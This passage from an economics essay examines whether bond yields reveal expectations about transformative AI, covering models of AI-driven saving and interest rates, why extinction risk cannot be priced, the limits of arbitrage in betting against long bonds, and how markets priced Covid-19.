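The race raises the interest rate on bonds because capital now has two benefits. It earns the usual return, and it gives its owner a larger share of the AI's work later. A bond pays only interest, so borrowers must offer a much higher rate to persuade anyone to hold one. Maresca calculates the rates in the first year for two sets of timelines, Cotra's and those of Metaculus, a forecasting website whose users put more weight on the next few years:

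| Timeline and strength of the race | One-year rate | Thirty-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, no race (λ = 0) | 3.1% | 7.2% |
| Cotra, λ = 1 | 9.9% | 12.2% |
| Cotra, λ = 4 | 10.9% | 13.3% |
| Metaculus, no race (λ = 0) | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Metaculus, λ = 1 | 16.3% | 12.5% |
| Metaculus, λ = 4 | 18.5% | 15.4% |

Without the race, the one-year rate hardly moves, because AI is unlikely to arrive within the year. Whether wealth counts at all matters much more than how strongly it counts.

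The size of these numbers depends on an implausible amount of saving. Households in the model start by saving around 80 percent of the economy's output. They expect to spend much more the next year, and under the Ramsey rule that expected growth pushes up the interest rate. With θ at 1, as Maresca assumes, a one-year rate of 9.9 percent corresponds to spending growth of roughly 9 percent. He calls the saving rates "admittedly extreme" and expects that obstacles missing from the model would moderate them in practice. If households saved less at the start, their spending would grow more slowly and the interest rate would be lower.

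The direction of the effect depends on the assumption that only capital counts towards a household's share of the AI's work. In reality, someone who owned bonds on the day of the invention might be able to sell them and buy a stake in AI. If bonds counted as much as capital, borrowers would no longer need to offer a higher rate to make up for bonds' lower strategic value. The extra saving would then lower the rate on bonds along with the return on capital, which falls in the model as households accumulate more capital. The 2025 result therefore assumes that bondholders will be unable to buy a stake in time, perhaps because the price of AI companies will jump first.

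In both papers, people try to save more because they expect AI to take their wages. The papers reach opposite results because they differ in which assets people can buy. In the 2025 paper, everyone can buy capital, the asset worth having, so bonds must pay more to compete. In the 2026 paper, some workers can buy only safe assets, so their money goes into bonds and the interest rate falls. According to The Breakdown, Maresca writes in the 2026 paper that the two models "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

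Real economies fall between the two models, because many workers own shares through their pensions and many others own none. Neither 16 percent nor zero is therefore a sensible forecast. A rise in household saving would fit both models, so it would be more useful to know whether worried workers put their money in shares or in savings accounts.

### Rates that rise first and fall later

Chow and colleagues expected a rich elite's reluctance to save to dominate the market. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, gives a reason to doubt this. He assumes that owners of capital enjoy being wealthy for its own sake, and not only for what they can buy. The richer they get, the more they want to save and the lower the return they will accept. If *W* is their wealth and κ (kappa) is the strength of this motive, the interest rate in a settled economy is

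*r* = ρ ÷ (1 + κ*W*)

Suppose ρ is 4 percent and κ*W* is 1, so the interest rate is 2 percent. If the owners' wealth triples, the rate falls to 1 percent.

AI can lower the interest rate in this model because it moves income from workers, who spend everything they earn, to owners, who save. A company that keeps buying machines normally gets less from each extra one, because it runs out of people to operate them. AI postpones this problem, since a data centre supplies something like extra workers. Wages still rise, because each worker has more equipment, but workers get a smaller share of total income. The economy can therefore settle in one of two stable states, one with little AI and a higher interest rate, and the other with a great deal of AI and a lower interest rate.

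Caballero shows that the economy moves from the low-AI state to the high-AI state only if investors are too optimistic for a time. They see good returns, expect them to last, and bid up the price of capital, so companies build more, and the demand for funds raises the interest rate during the building. The optimism fades as returns disappoint. For example, if investors first expect an extra return of 4 percentage points and learn at an initial rate of 0.25 a year, their estimate falls to 2 points after four years and 1 point after twelve. If companies have built enough by the time the optimism fades, share prices fall but the data centres remain, and the economy moves on to the high-AI state, where interest rates are lower. Otherwise, the boom collapses.

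Caballero uses the model as an illustration and does not estimate how much rates would rise or fall. The model also has no growth in its steady states. In his formula, any continuing growth in the owners' spending would add to the interest rate, so lasting growth of 30 percent would probably outweigh the effect of their saving. His low rates apply to a world that AI has made richer but whose growth is no longer faster than before.

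The order of events matters for long bonds. Suppose investors expected short-term real rates of 4 percent for ten years of building and 1 percent for the next twenty. Ignoring the term premium, the ten-year yield would be 4 percent and the thirty-year yield 2 percent. If both had been 2.5 percent before, AI would have raised the ten-year yield and lowered the thirty-year yield. The investors in Caballero's model might not foresee the later fall in rates, because while they are optimistic they expect to remain so.

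The Bank for International Settlements, which the world's central banks own, considers a similar reversal in *Progress and peril* (2026). It describes four scenarios for the natural rate of interest, using a simulation that it credits to a 2026 paper by Rungcharoenkitkul. The simulation has two kinds of household, workers and owners of capital, who spend different shares of any extra income.

If AI changes little, growth continues at 2 percent and the natural rate stays where it was. If AI raises growth by a fixed amount, or if it starts improving itself and growth keeps accelerating, extra capital becomes more productive and the natural rate rises. In the fourth scenario, which the BIS calls the demand bottleneck, workers who lose their jobs stop buying things. Companies expect fewer customers and stop investing in further automation. Growth first rises and then falls below its old trend,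 and the natural rate does the same.

The BIS says the outcome depends on how much AI profits rely on consumer spending, how quickly competition reduces those profits, and how fast AI products and equipment become obsolete. Nobody can measure these well yet. The bottleneck also occurs only if neither governments nor rich households spend enough to make up for the lost customers.

Even so, the bottleneck scenario fits the 2023 theory quite well. Interest rates fall because growth falls, so low long-term yields would correctly indicate that AI was not going to transform the economy. Maresca's 2026 model challenges the theory more seriously, because its low rates occur during rapid growth.

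The natural rates in the BIS scenarios are also modest. The *Annual Economic Report 2026* charts the natural rate in 2040 on an axis that ends at 2 percent, even though the chart includes the scenario of self-improving AI. Chow and colleagues considered a rate of about 31 percent for an economy already growing at 30 percent. Much of the gap comes from how much growth each group assumes, and how soon.

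| Model | Assumption that drives the result | Effect on interest rates | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramsey rule with precautionary saving | AI could leave people poorer than they would have been | Up or down | With θ at 1, a standard deviation of 14 points cancels one extra point of growth |
| New goods, from Decker's post on Marginal Revolution | New products keep an extra dollar valuable | Smaller rise, or a fall | No estimate |
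| Maresca's 2026 model | Some workers can buy only safe assets | Down | Safe rate near zero, with growth of 11% |
| Maresca's 2025 model | Everyone can buy capital, and only capital gives a claim on AI's work | Up | One-year rate of 10–16%, against about 3% |
| Caballero | Owners save more as they get richer | Up during the boom, lower afterwards | No estimate |
| BIS, self-improving AI | AI drives its own growth | Up | About 2% at most in 2040 |
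| BIS, demand bottleneck | Displaced workers stop spending | Up, then below the starting level | Below 2% in 2040 |

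## What prices can register about extinction or AI takeover

The models that predict lower interest rates all assume that people survive and still have a use for their money. Extinction would leave nobody to use it, which limits what we can learn from any price about how much people fear extinction.

### Why nobody can collect on extinction

Suppose a contract pays $100 if AI has killed everyone within ten years. A buyer who sees a 20 percent chance of this should not pay even $1 for the contract, because nobody would be alive to collect the money. In the formula price = *E*[*M* × *Y*], the weight *M* is zero in every future without people, so a payment due only in those futures adds nothing to the price. A contract that pays $100 if humanity survives is worth exactly as much as a safe bond, since bondholders also collect only if humanity survives. Prediction market prices would therefore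 imply a near-zero chance of extinction, whatever traders believed.

Fear of extinction lowers the price of a bond and of every other payment due on the same date by the same share. Their relative prices would stay the same, so Andrews and Farboodi can use the ratio of two bond prices to check whether a move in yields came only from such fears. The fears lower the price of all future money in terms of money today, which means a higher interest rate.

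The only way to bet on extinction is therefore to take out an ordinary loan, receiving money now and promising to repay it later. If the safe rate is 3 percent, a sceptic who lends $100 for ten years wants $134 back. A believer who sees a 20 percent chance that she will never have to repay should agree to as much as $168, so they can settle on an amount that suits them both. But she gains only if she spends the money before extinction, so the prospect of extinction can affect interest rates only through people who decide to spend more and save less today.

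### How much more a believer spends

The size of this effect is easiest to calculate when θ is 1, which economists call log utility. A person with these preferences divides her wealth (including her future wages) across the years in proportion to how much she cares about each. If ρ is 1 percent and she expects to live forever, or cares about her descendants as much as herself, next year counts 99 percent as much as this year, the year after 98 percent, and so on. If this year has a weight of 1, the weights add up to 101, so she spends 1/101 of her wealth this year, or about 1 percent.

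Now suppose she comes to believe there is a 20 percent chance of extinction in the next ten years, or about 2.2 percent a year (0.978¹⁰ ≈ 0.8). If she thinks the risk will continue at that rate, the weights shrink by 3.2 percent a year and add up to 31.5, so she spends about 3.2 percent of her wealth. In general, she spends roughly ρ + *m* of it each year. The interest rate doesn't affect this share, because a higher rate makes saving more rewarding but also makes her richer, and with log utility the two effects cancel.

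Tripling one's spending barely affects interest rates if few people do it. Suppose believers hold 0.1 percent of all wealth. Because they spend three times as fast as everyone else, they account for about 0.3 percent of all spending. In an economy of people with log utility, the interest rate equals the growth rate plus the average of everyone's ρ + *m*, weighted by spending. Believers therefore raise the rate by 0.3 percent of 2.2 points, or 0.007 points, which is less than one basis point.

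| Share of all wealth that believers hold | Rise in the interest rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.007 |
| 1% | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.6 |
| 20% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.7 |
| 100% | 2.2 |

For interest rates to rise by one percentage point, believers would need to hold a fifth of the world's wealth. Even then the rise would fade, because believers spend faster than everyone else and their share of wealth would shrink. In this example, their wealth relative to other people's halves about every thirty years.

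An ownership share of 0.1 percent is a plausible guess. A commenter on the 2023 post estimated that investors acting on the view that AGI would arrive by the 2030s had less than $1 trillion between them. That is around 0.2 percent of the world's wealth, and some of those investors presumably expected AGI to go well.

The example also exaggerates how much a believer would change her spending, because it assumes the danger never passes. Many people who worry about AI think humanity will either die out in the next decade or so or learn to control the technology. If the 2.2 percent risk ends after ten years, the weights add up to about 82, and she spends only 1.2 percent of her wealth, compared with 1 percent if there were no risk. She spends so little because she still has a four-in-five chance of a very long future to save for.

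### Betting that other people will notice

Professional investors usually move prices by trading ahead of everyone else, not by changing their own spending. For instance, they might bet against government bonds, as Chow, Halperin and Mazlish suggested people with short timelines should do.

Jakob (2023), in *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, replied that the bet ties up an investor's capital until she has little use for it, because by then she is either dead or so rich that the money hardly matters. Jakob imagines a machine that will pay out $100 on an unknown date, plus compensation for the wait. Patient investors would pay $99 for it today. But if the payout comes one day after transformative AI, whoever owns the machine then gets nothing useful from it. Nobody will want to buy it just before that, and by the same reasoning nobody will want it today.

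A bet against bonds can pay out before the AI arrives if yields rise first. Jakob replies that yields will rise only if many ordinary savers become convinced, so the bet depends on when the public will notice. An informed investor can spend more herself, but nobody is rich enough to move yields that way. Someone with $10 billion who followed the log-utility rule would have to find a way to spend $320 million a year. Jakob estimates that tens of millions of people would have to change their saving, and concludes that interest rates reflect the views of the upper middle class in America and Europe more than those of the best-informed investors.

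Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, made a related argument in the comments on the post. Traders who foresee a pandemic can profit when it arrives, because everyone then agrees that it has happened and prices adjust. If AI kills everyone, prices never get the chance to adjust, so a bond trader who predicted it can't profit. If she is wrong, she will be embarrassed and lose her job. He therefore takes low yields as evidence that traders don't expect the public to become convinced in the next few years that it is about to die. He thinks an asteroid would be different, since people could at least agree that it was coming.

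The authors answered that this "proves too much", because every trade relies on the market price eventually moving to the correct one. They have a point about the many trades that depend on persuading other investors. But most trades can also make money in another way. Someone who buys shares in an undervalued company can hold them and collect the dividends even if no other investor ever agrees with her. A correct forecast of extinction has no comparable payoff, which seems to be the difference the authors were asking their critics to identify.

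Chow and colleagues' other reply is stronger. They had already conceded in the post that the market might never have a chance to correct if extinction came overnight, but they argued that anyone who refuses the bet for this reason must both expect a sudden takeover and doubt that investors are good at finding mispriced assets. If AI transforms the economy over several years before it becomes dangerous, yields should rise while there is still time to enjoy the profits. One commenter who defended the post thought that faster growth and greater danger would probably come before any sudden takeover, but agreed that prices cannot rule out an AI that changes little until it kills everyone.

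Chow and colleagues also point out that someone who expects catastrophe can benefit from borrowing even if the market never corrects, since she already has the money. This is true, but the amounts are small. She can borrow against her house, but as one reader objected, nobody will make a large unsecured loan that falls due in fifteen years or more, because most people who wanted one would default.

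A last difficulty is that financial firms may not do the research. In a comment on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, a companion to the 2023 post, one reader observed that banks pay analysts to compare one company with another, but pay nobody to work out whether the chance of the world ending is 1 percent or 10 percent. Fund managers have little reason to sell that research, because a client who learned the answer might spend her money instead of investing it.

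### Planning for the worlds one survives

All of this assumes that people who fear extinction want to spend more. Another reader of the 2023 post doubted this, arguing that people should plan for the futures in which humanity survives. The reader compared this to "playing to your outs" in card games, where a player who will lose unless the next card is an ace should play as though it will be, because her choices don't matter otherwise.

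The reader imagined that Alice and Bob both see a 50 percent chance that the Earth will explode tomorrow. Bob offers Alice $1 million today for her $1.5 million holiday home, which she will hand over the day after tomorrow. By the 2023 post's reasoning she should accept, since she is certain to gain $1 million and has only a 50 percent chance of losing the house. But if the Earth survives, she is $500,000 poorer, and if it doesn't, she dies whether or not she took the offer. Accepting makes sense only if she would greatly enjoy having $1 million for one day.

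One day is too short for children, travel or early retirement, but a person who fears extinction within ten years has time for them. The card player's analogy also leaves out that Alice enjoys what she spends today even if she dies tomorrow, whereas a card player cares only about who wins. She benefits from her spending whether or not she survives, but from her savings only if she does.

A weaker version of the reader's doubt holds, because the gain from spending early can be small. Another commenter considered a woman who has $5 million to spend over fifty years, earns no interest, and learns that there is a 50 percent chance the world will end in five. With log utility, her best plan is to spend $182,000 a year for five years and $91,000 a year after that, instead of $100,000 throughout. But switching plans benefits her only as much as spending 3 percent more every year under the old plan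 would have. If she had to borrow at a high rate, or disliked thinking about it, she might reasonably carry on as before. There is little evidence on how people actually respond to such risks, but some comes from Cold War studies of people who feared nuclear war.

### Takeover, survivable disaster and abundance

An AI catastrophe need not kill everyone, and its effect on bond prices depends on how much people would want a dollar afterwards and whether the bond would still pay. With ρ at 1 percent, θ at 1 and ordinary growth of 2 percent, a ten-year bond that pays $100 sells for $74. The table shows its price and yield if investors see a 20 percent chance of each outcome before the bond pays out.

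| Outcome with a 20% chance | Worth of a dollar there, compared with an ordinary future | Bond pays | Price today | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | – | $100 | $74 | 3.0% |
| Extinction | Nothing | – | $59 | 5.3% |
| Abundance for everyone | Almost nothing | $100 | $59 | 5.3% |
| Takeover that cancels all debts | High | Nothing | $59 | 5.3% |
| Takeover that halves people's spending and the bond's payment | Double | $50 | $74 | 3.0% |
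| Disaster that halves people's spending | Double | $100 | $89 | 1.2% |

Extinction and abundance produce the same yield, much as they did in the model with Cotra's timeline, so a rise in yields alone cannot show whether investors have become more hopeful or more frightened. Under abundance, the dollar's value falls to exactly zero only if everyone can consume without limit, and even a very rich economy would still have scarce things, such as beachfront land. In the earlier example of a boom that makes people 2,600 times richer, a dollar would keep about 2 percent of its value if θ were 0.5 instead of 1. The two outcomes also differ for traders, because people can still settle bets after a boom but not after extinction, even if the winnings no longer matter much.

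In a takeover, people live on but an AI system, or whoever controls it, decides what they own. A survivor might badly want the $100, but if the new rulers do not honour the old government's debts, the bond is worth nothing to her. Its yield rises as it would before extinction, but here the rise compensates investors for default, not for money losing its use. People who expected a takeover would also want to spend their savings on things they could enjoy beforehand. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* suggests that the prices of enjoyable goods might jump as people hurried to spend their wealth before they died or became disempowered. A takeover that left some property rights intact could raise or lower yields, and the table includes a case where the two effects cancel exactly.

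The risk of a disaster that most people would survive pushes yields down, because people save more to prepare for a worse future. If investors feared that AI would help someone cause a pandemic that halved the survivors' spending, they would pay more today for a safe bond. Andrews and Farboodi trace this mechanism to Robert Barro's 2006 work on rare disasters, and Chow and colleagues accept that such risks probably lower real rates through precautionary saving. The mechanism works only if the government that issued the bond can still repay it.

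This makes low yields harder to interpret, because fear of one catastrophe can cancel out the effect of fear of another. With θ at 1, a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of a disaster that halves spending leave the yield in the table at 3 percent. With θ at 2, a 5 percent chance of the disaster is enough to offset a 15 percent chance of extinction. A commenter on the post explained this asymmetry by noting that a dollar's value can't fall below zero but can rise without limit as people become poorer.

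A reply that appears to come from one of the authors granted the point, saying that the level of rates was consistent with some chance of transformative AI and a possibly smaller chance of "a second dark age". The writer thought a dark age unlikely and wondered what could cause one other than a collapse in innovation or birth rates. AI itself is an obvious candidate. The commenter who expected danger to grow before any sudden takeover gave terrorism and war as examples, and thought yields would rise in time for traders to profit. But most people survive most wars, so investors who watched AI cause its first serious war might rush to buy government bonds. Yields would then fall in the years when a bet against those bonds was supposed to pay off.

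## Whether investors who expect AGI can move prices

Low yields are evidence against AGI arriving soon only if investors would have pushed them up had the evidence pointed the other way. Chow and colleagues accept this in their academic paper, where they say their inference holds only to the extent that financial markets are good at gathering information. Investors can profit by spotting a wrong price, which is a good reason to trust a company's share price when dozens of analysts forecast its next earnings and everyone learns the result within weeks. It is a weaker reason to trust prices when the event has no precedent and may be decades away.

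Prices can be wrong even if nobody can reliably beat the market, because a price can stay wrong for years while the cost of betting against it cancels out the profit. In Conversable Economist's *Interview with Eugene Fama* (2025), Fama says that whether a share is efficiently priced depends on the investor. It isn't for an insider with special information, but very few professional investors show signs of knowing anything the price doesn't already reflect, and for the general public the market is efficient. His view concerns who earns unusual profits, so it can't settle whether yields price AGI correctly.

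### The bet against long bonds

The simplest way to make the bet that Chow and colleagues suggest is to short long-term government bonds, which means borrowing a bond, selling it, and buying one back later to return to the lender. For example, a zero-coupon bond that pays $100, adjusted for inflation, in thirty years sells for $47.67 at a real yield of 2.5 percent. If the yield jumps to 4.5 percent, the price falls 44 percent to $26.70, and the short-seller keeps the difference of about $21.

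Taking out a long fixed-rate loan is the same bet as shorting a long-term bond. Suppose someone borrows $47.67 and promises to repay $100 in thirty years. If interest rates then jump, they can buy a bond for $26.70 that will pay off the debt. Unlike a short-seller, the borrower can't be made to repay early.

The profit from shorting a bond depends on when its yield jumps. The short-seller must pay the bond's lender the return the lender would have earned, here 2.5 percent a year, while the cash from the sale earns only the short-term rate. If that rate is 1 percent after inflation, she loses 1.5 percent of the position every year she waits. The bond also gets closer to maturity, so a later jump in yield lowers its price less.

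| When the yield jumps from 2.5% to 4.5% | Profit on a bond sold for $47.67 |
|---|---|
| At once | $21 |
| After 5 years | $17 |
| After 10 years | $11 |
| After 15 years | $4 |
| After 20 years | −$6 |
| Never | −$36 |

A trader who thinks the jump is years away does better to wait and bet later. Holding the position for another year is worthwhile only if she sees more than about a 3 percent chance that the yield will jump that year. If every informed trader puts the chance at 2 percent, none of them sells and the yield doesn't move, even if they all expect AGI eventually. The threshold was lower in May 2023, when the thirty-year real rate was only 0.4 points above the one-year rate. At that gap, a 1 percent chance per year would have been enough.

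The yield may also fall before it rises. Suppose she shorts $1 million of these bonds and deposits $300,000 with her broker as security. If the yield drops from 2.5 to 1.5 percent, the bonds gain 34 percent and she loses more than her deposit. The broker would demand more money long before that, and would close the position if she couldn't pay. Moves of this size happen for reasons unrelated to AI, as in 2022. Long-term yields also often fall in recessions, so the bet tends to lose money when she can least afford it. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that the market could move the wrong way first and force a trader out.

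They also mention funds that do the shorting for small investors, including one that aims to gain three times what long-term Treasuries lose each day. They estimate that it would return 162 percent if yields rose by three percentage points. But a fund that resets its bet every day loses money when prices swing back and forth. If the bonds fall 10 percent one day and return to their original price the next, the fund gains 30 percent and then loses a third, leaving $87 of every $100.

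Anyone who made the simple bet when the post appeared has probably made money so far. The thirty-year real yield rose from 1.6 percent at the end of 2022 to 2.75 percent in March 2026, which would have cut the real price of a thirty-year zero-coupon bond by about 22 percent. The profit does not show that these investors were right about AI, because several other things push yields up.

### Why a wrong price can last

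Professional traders mostly bet with other people's money. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997) why this can stop them from correcting a price. Clients can't easily tell whether a strategy is sound, so they judge the manager by her returns. When a wrong price becomes more wrong, she loses money, clients withdraw theirs, and she has to close her positions just when they promise the most. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, a manager who has put *D* of her *F* dollars into such a position ends the period with

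*F* − *a* × *D* × (loss per dollar)

where *a* measures how strongly clients react. If *a* is 1, they leave their money alone. If *a* is 3, they withdraw two dollars for every dollar she loses.

Suppose she manages $100 million and shorts $50 million of the thirty-year bond, and the yield then falls from 2.5 to 1.5 percent. She loses $17 million. With *a* at 3, she is left with $49 million, although the bond is now a better short. A manager who foresees this will bet less from the start. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, everyone learns the true value at a fixed date. A bet on AGI has no such date, so clients would need more patience than in the model.

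Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz identified another limit in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If prices already reflected everything anyone could find out, nobody would pay for research, and prices would then stop reflecting that information. Prices therefore have to stay wrong by enough to reward the people who do the research, and they reflect less of the information when it costs more to get.

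A large fund can research AI timelines for little money, but tying up capital until other investors agree is expensive. Suppose a fund needs an extra 3 percent a year to make a position worthwhile and expects other investors to take ten years to agree. It will ignore a bond that is overpriced by less than 34 percent. For a thirty-year bond, that means a yield one percentage point too low. By the earlier formula, a 26 percent chance of transformative AI within thirty years could raise the yield by that much. A fund that can borrow cheaply may need only an extra 1 percent a year, but it would still ignore a chance of about 10 percent.

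The same arithmetic supports Chow and colleagues' strongest claim. Under Cotra's timeline, their model implied a thirty-year yield about three percentage points higher, so betting against the bond would earn an extra 3 percent a year even if the correction took thirty years. Funds could overlook a moderate chance of AGI without giving up a worthwhile profit, but they would give one up by overlooking a large chance, unless they doubted that other investors would ever notice it.

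In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Cliff Asness Believes Markets Are Getting Dumber* (2025), Asness, of the investment firm AQR, argues that social media and low interest rates, among other things, have moved share prices away from companies' true values and delayed corrections. His argument is about shares, and it may apply less to Treasuries, which have fewer excitable small investors. If corrections have slowed in markets generally, however, a trader who bets against a popular view has to stay solvent for longer than before.

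### What traders study, and how much money believers have

A commenter on the 2023 post, who traded interest rates for a large hedge fund, told Halperin and colleagues that nobody in those markets talked about AI causing a huge rise in growth. The trader thought yields would barely react even if the idea caught on, because bond traders seldom price events more than a year or two ahead, including those with a known date, such as the Y2K computer bug or a contentious Italian election. A war or a pandemic could ruin a ten-year bet before it paid off, even if the forecast was sound.

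The trader's most practical objection was that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would not let speculators keep long-term rates high. If they drove rates up ten years before a boom, more expensive loans would hurt the economy now, so the Fed would cut its overnight rate and, if necessary, buy bonds until the speculators lost money. This seems right if only traders believe in the boom. If households believe in it too, they will spend more, the economy will not need help, and cutting rates would only cause inflation. The Fed would then have to let rates rise. By this reasoning, as by Jakob's, yields depend on what ordinary savers come to believe.

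Another reader thought that some investors had a rough probability for transformative AI within five or ten years, but that almost none had one for thirty years out, because they did not expect to forecast that far ahead better than chance. Halperin and colleagues cited prominent investors who had openly bet on AGI, such as Cathie Wood and Masayoshi Son, as proof that the idea was no secret. But both had invested in companies, and a belief that leads people to buy technology shares may not affect bond yields.

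Believers also need enough money to move prices. The commenter who put their capital at under $1 trillion added that if they all rushed into chip, cloud and AI companies, they could buy only a small part of those industries before sceptics sold to them at the higher prices. The authors answered that prices can move without much trading, citing the no-trade theorem. Under this theorem, if traders are rational and know this about each other, good news raises a price without anyone buying, because nobody will sell to a person who evidently knows more. But this requires sceptics to treat a believer's offer to buy as a sign that she knows something, and a pension fund manager who thinks AGI is science fiction will sell to her anyway.

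Investors who expect AGI and short bonds create extra bonds for others to hold. If they shorted $100 billion of thirty-year zero-coupon bonds, a one-percentage-point rise in yields would cost the buyers about $30 billion. By the post's figures, private investors in Treasuries already stand to lose around $680 billion from such a rise, so they would be taking on about 4 percent more risk and would probably ask for only a slightly higher yield. Shorting $1 trillion would add 44 percent, which they would certainly notice. But no investor who expects AGI would put everything into this one trade, and several commenters preferred AI shares because they expected a better return.

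The same commenter gave prediction markets as an example of informed money failing to correct prices. After the 2020 US election, people could bet on whether Donald Trump would overturn the result. Well-informed bettors stood to profit by correcting the odds, and the commenter was among those who made a lot of money betting that he would not, but partisan "dumb money" outweighed them for a while. The authors replied that these markets are tiny next to government bonds and limit how much each person can bet. The commenter answered that the odds were also wrong on cryptocurrency markets without such limits, where some people made hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

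Bets on the election settled within months, and the winners then had more money to correct the next mistake in market prices. Markets improve when similar events recur, because capital shifts to the people who forecast them well. Nobody has built up capital by correctly forecasting the arrival of AGI. The people who have grown rich from AI shares may be good at forecasting AI progress, but their record covers only the years before AI transforms the economy.

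One defender of the post argued that critics who say traders have not thought about AGI are rejecting the efficient market hypothesis, and should therefore be taking the enormous profit on offer. The argument is weaker against someone who, like Jakob, doubts that other people will change their minds in time. Another defender found such doubts implausible, because AI that was about to transform the world would first put many people visibly out of work, and only a fairly small number of traders would have to notice. A critic thought the world might realise only one to three years before AGI arrives. If so, yields would be informative in the last few years before AGI but would have been weak evidence in 2023.

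### How fast markets priced Covid-19

Both sides used Covid-19 as their test case. Scientists had warned of a pandemic for decades, and anyone could follow the number of cases daily. The Centers for Disease Control confirmed the first American case on 21 January 2020. Yet the S&P 500 index of large American companies closed at a record of about 3,386 on 19 February, according to *The Market Underappreciated the Risk of a Pandemic*, from the Tuck School of Business. The VIX, which measures how much investors expect share prices to move over the next month, stood at about 14 that day, below its usual level of 20. By 23 March the S&P 500 had lost a third of its value.

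Some people saw the danger before the market did. One member of the Effective Altruism Forum published a warning on 26 January, and a journalist who commented on the 2023 post recalled making plans on 6 February to spend weeks indoors. But others recalled that in a forecasting tournament in mid-January, only one participant gave better than even odds that the disease would kill 10,000 people. A commenter who had criticised the market's delay changed his mind after studying a timeline of cases. He found that 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries besides China each reported ten or more new cases, almost exactly when share prices began to fall.

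Some investors reacted to COVID-19 sooner than others. Shares in American companies that depended on China did worse than others from late January, a month before the market as a whole fell. *What Do Index Options Teach Us About COVID-19?* uses option prices to estimate how likely investors thought various levels of the S&P 500 were. On 20 February these probabilities showed no sign of the crisis, but by 16 March they had two peaks, one of them at a level that implied a crash. Companies bought protection against a crash before the index fell, while small investors bought it when the index was already recovering.

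The best evidence that investors made a mistake comes from after the crash had begun. Cheng (2020), in *Volatility Markets Underreacted to the Early Stages of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, compared the price of VIX futures, which are bets on the future level of the VIX, with a statistical forecast that investors could have made at the time. In late February and early March, futures prices rose slowly, ending up far below the forecast, and they stayed below it until mid-April. The VIX was already at 33 on 2 March, and Cheng shows that an investor who bought futures around then, using only information available that day, would have made large profits. Like every such test, this one depends on the forecast being sensible.

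It is harder to say that shares were too expensive in mid-February 2020. China was containing its outbreak, and an investor could reasonably have expected modest damage elsewhere. A commenter observed that someone who bought the S&P 500 on 20 February had gained about 20 percent by January 2023. Perhaps investors overreacted in March instead.

Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from the episode. People who foresaw the pandemic could make money just by predicting that others would soon become frightened and pay more for options. But he knew of nobody who had predicted the whole sequence of a crash, a steeper recovery after the Fed intervened, and high inflation later. Shorting bonds because of AGI requires a similarly long chain of predictions about savers, governments and the Fed, so a trader who is right about the technology could still be wrong about yields.

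Bond investors would find AGI harder to price than share investors found Covid-19, because AGI has no precedent and there is no daily count to follow. But the delay in 2020 was about a month, which would hardly matter for an event that gave several years of warning. The episode is a reason to distrust the market in the last months before a sudden takeover, but it does not show that investors could ignore strong public evidence for a decade.

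### Signs that bond traders had begun to look

The clearest sign would be a rise in long-term real yields that short-term rates do not explain. If the ten-year real yield were 2 percent and the thirty-year real yield 4 percent, investors would be requiring a real return of about 5 percent a year over the final twenty years. That would suggest they expected a very different economy by the 2040s.

Worries about government debt could produce the same pattern, so it would help to look at other assets. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) argues that beliefs about transformative AI should affect many kinds of planning for the future, and therefore the prices of long-term assets with no direct connection to AI. A rise in real yields in several countries at once, including those with low debt, would be harder to explain by worries about one government's debt.

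According to one commenter, financial analysts in 2023 hardly discussed AGI, and those who mentioned it generally said they would not consider it. If bond analysts began to publish probabilities for AGI and argue about its effect on yields, a low yield would be much stronger evidence against AGI than it was then, because it would reflect a judgement about AGI rather than a failure to consider it. Prompt moves in yields after AI news, in either direction, would also show that someone in the bond market was following AI. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell around model releases, which is some evidence that this has started to happen, provided AI caused the falls.

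Options on long-term interest rates could reveal a minority view that yields don't show. If some investors feared a sudden jump in yields while most expected nothing unusual, the distribution of future yields implied by option prices might have two peaks, as the equivalent distribution for shares did in March 2020. Chow and colleagues would also like liquid markets in contracts tied to economic growth decades ahead, such as bonds whose payments rise with GDP. The prices of these contracts would reflect expected growth more directly than yields do, but would be no better at showing whether investors fear extinction.

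## Historical data on growth, fear of death and interest rates

The 2023 theory rests on the claims that real interest rates are higher when people expect faster growth and that people save less when they expect to die sooner. Historical data can test both claims, but no rich country has ever grown at 30 percent a year for a decade, so the data are better evidence about the direction of these effects than about their size.

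### Real yields and the growth that followed

Chow and colleagues compared the real yield on inflation-linked bonds on the last trading day of each year with GDP growth over the next 10, 15 or 20 years. Their data start in 1985 for Britain, 1991 for Canada, 1995 for Australia and 1999 for the United States, and run to 2022. At all three horizons, fast growth tended to follow high yields. In a footnote, they use this pattern to predict ten years of growth from the yields at the end of 2022, though they warn that this takes the numbers "far too seriously". The American yield of 1.6 percent implies growth of 2.6 percent a year, and the British yield of −0.2 percent implies 0.7 percent. Each extra percentage point of yield therefore goes with roughly one extra point of growth, and predicting 30 percent growth this way would take a yield of about 28 percent.

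The data points provide less evidence than their number suggests because the ten-year periods overlap. For example, growth from 2000 to 2010 and growth from 2001 to 2011 share nine years. The four countries have only about ten non-overlapping ten-year periods between them, and many of those include the same global recession. The paper has twenty-year yields only for Britain and America, which have one complete twenty-year period each.

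Yields and growth also both drifted down over these decades, so they would appear linked even if neither affected the other. Rachel estimates that the natural rate in advanced economies was above 7 percent in the early 1980s and is now between 0 and 1.2 percent. He attributes the fall partly to slower productivity growth and partly to people saving more for longer retirements. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, list cheaper capital goods and a surge in savings from emerging economies among the other causes. Chow and colleagues reply that growth on the scale of transformative AI would outweigh everything else. That is true if everyone is sure the boom is coming, but an uncertain boom might add two or three percentage points to long-term yields, less than these slower changes have already subtracted.

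### Forecasts from 89 countries

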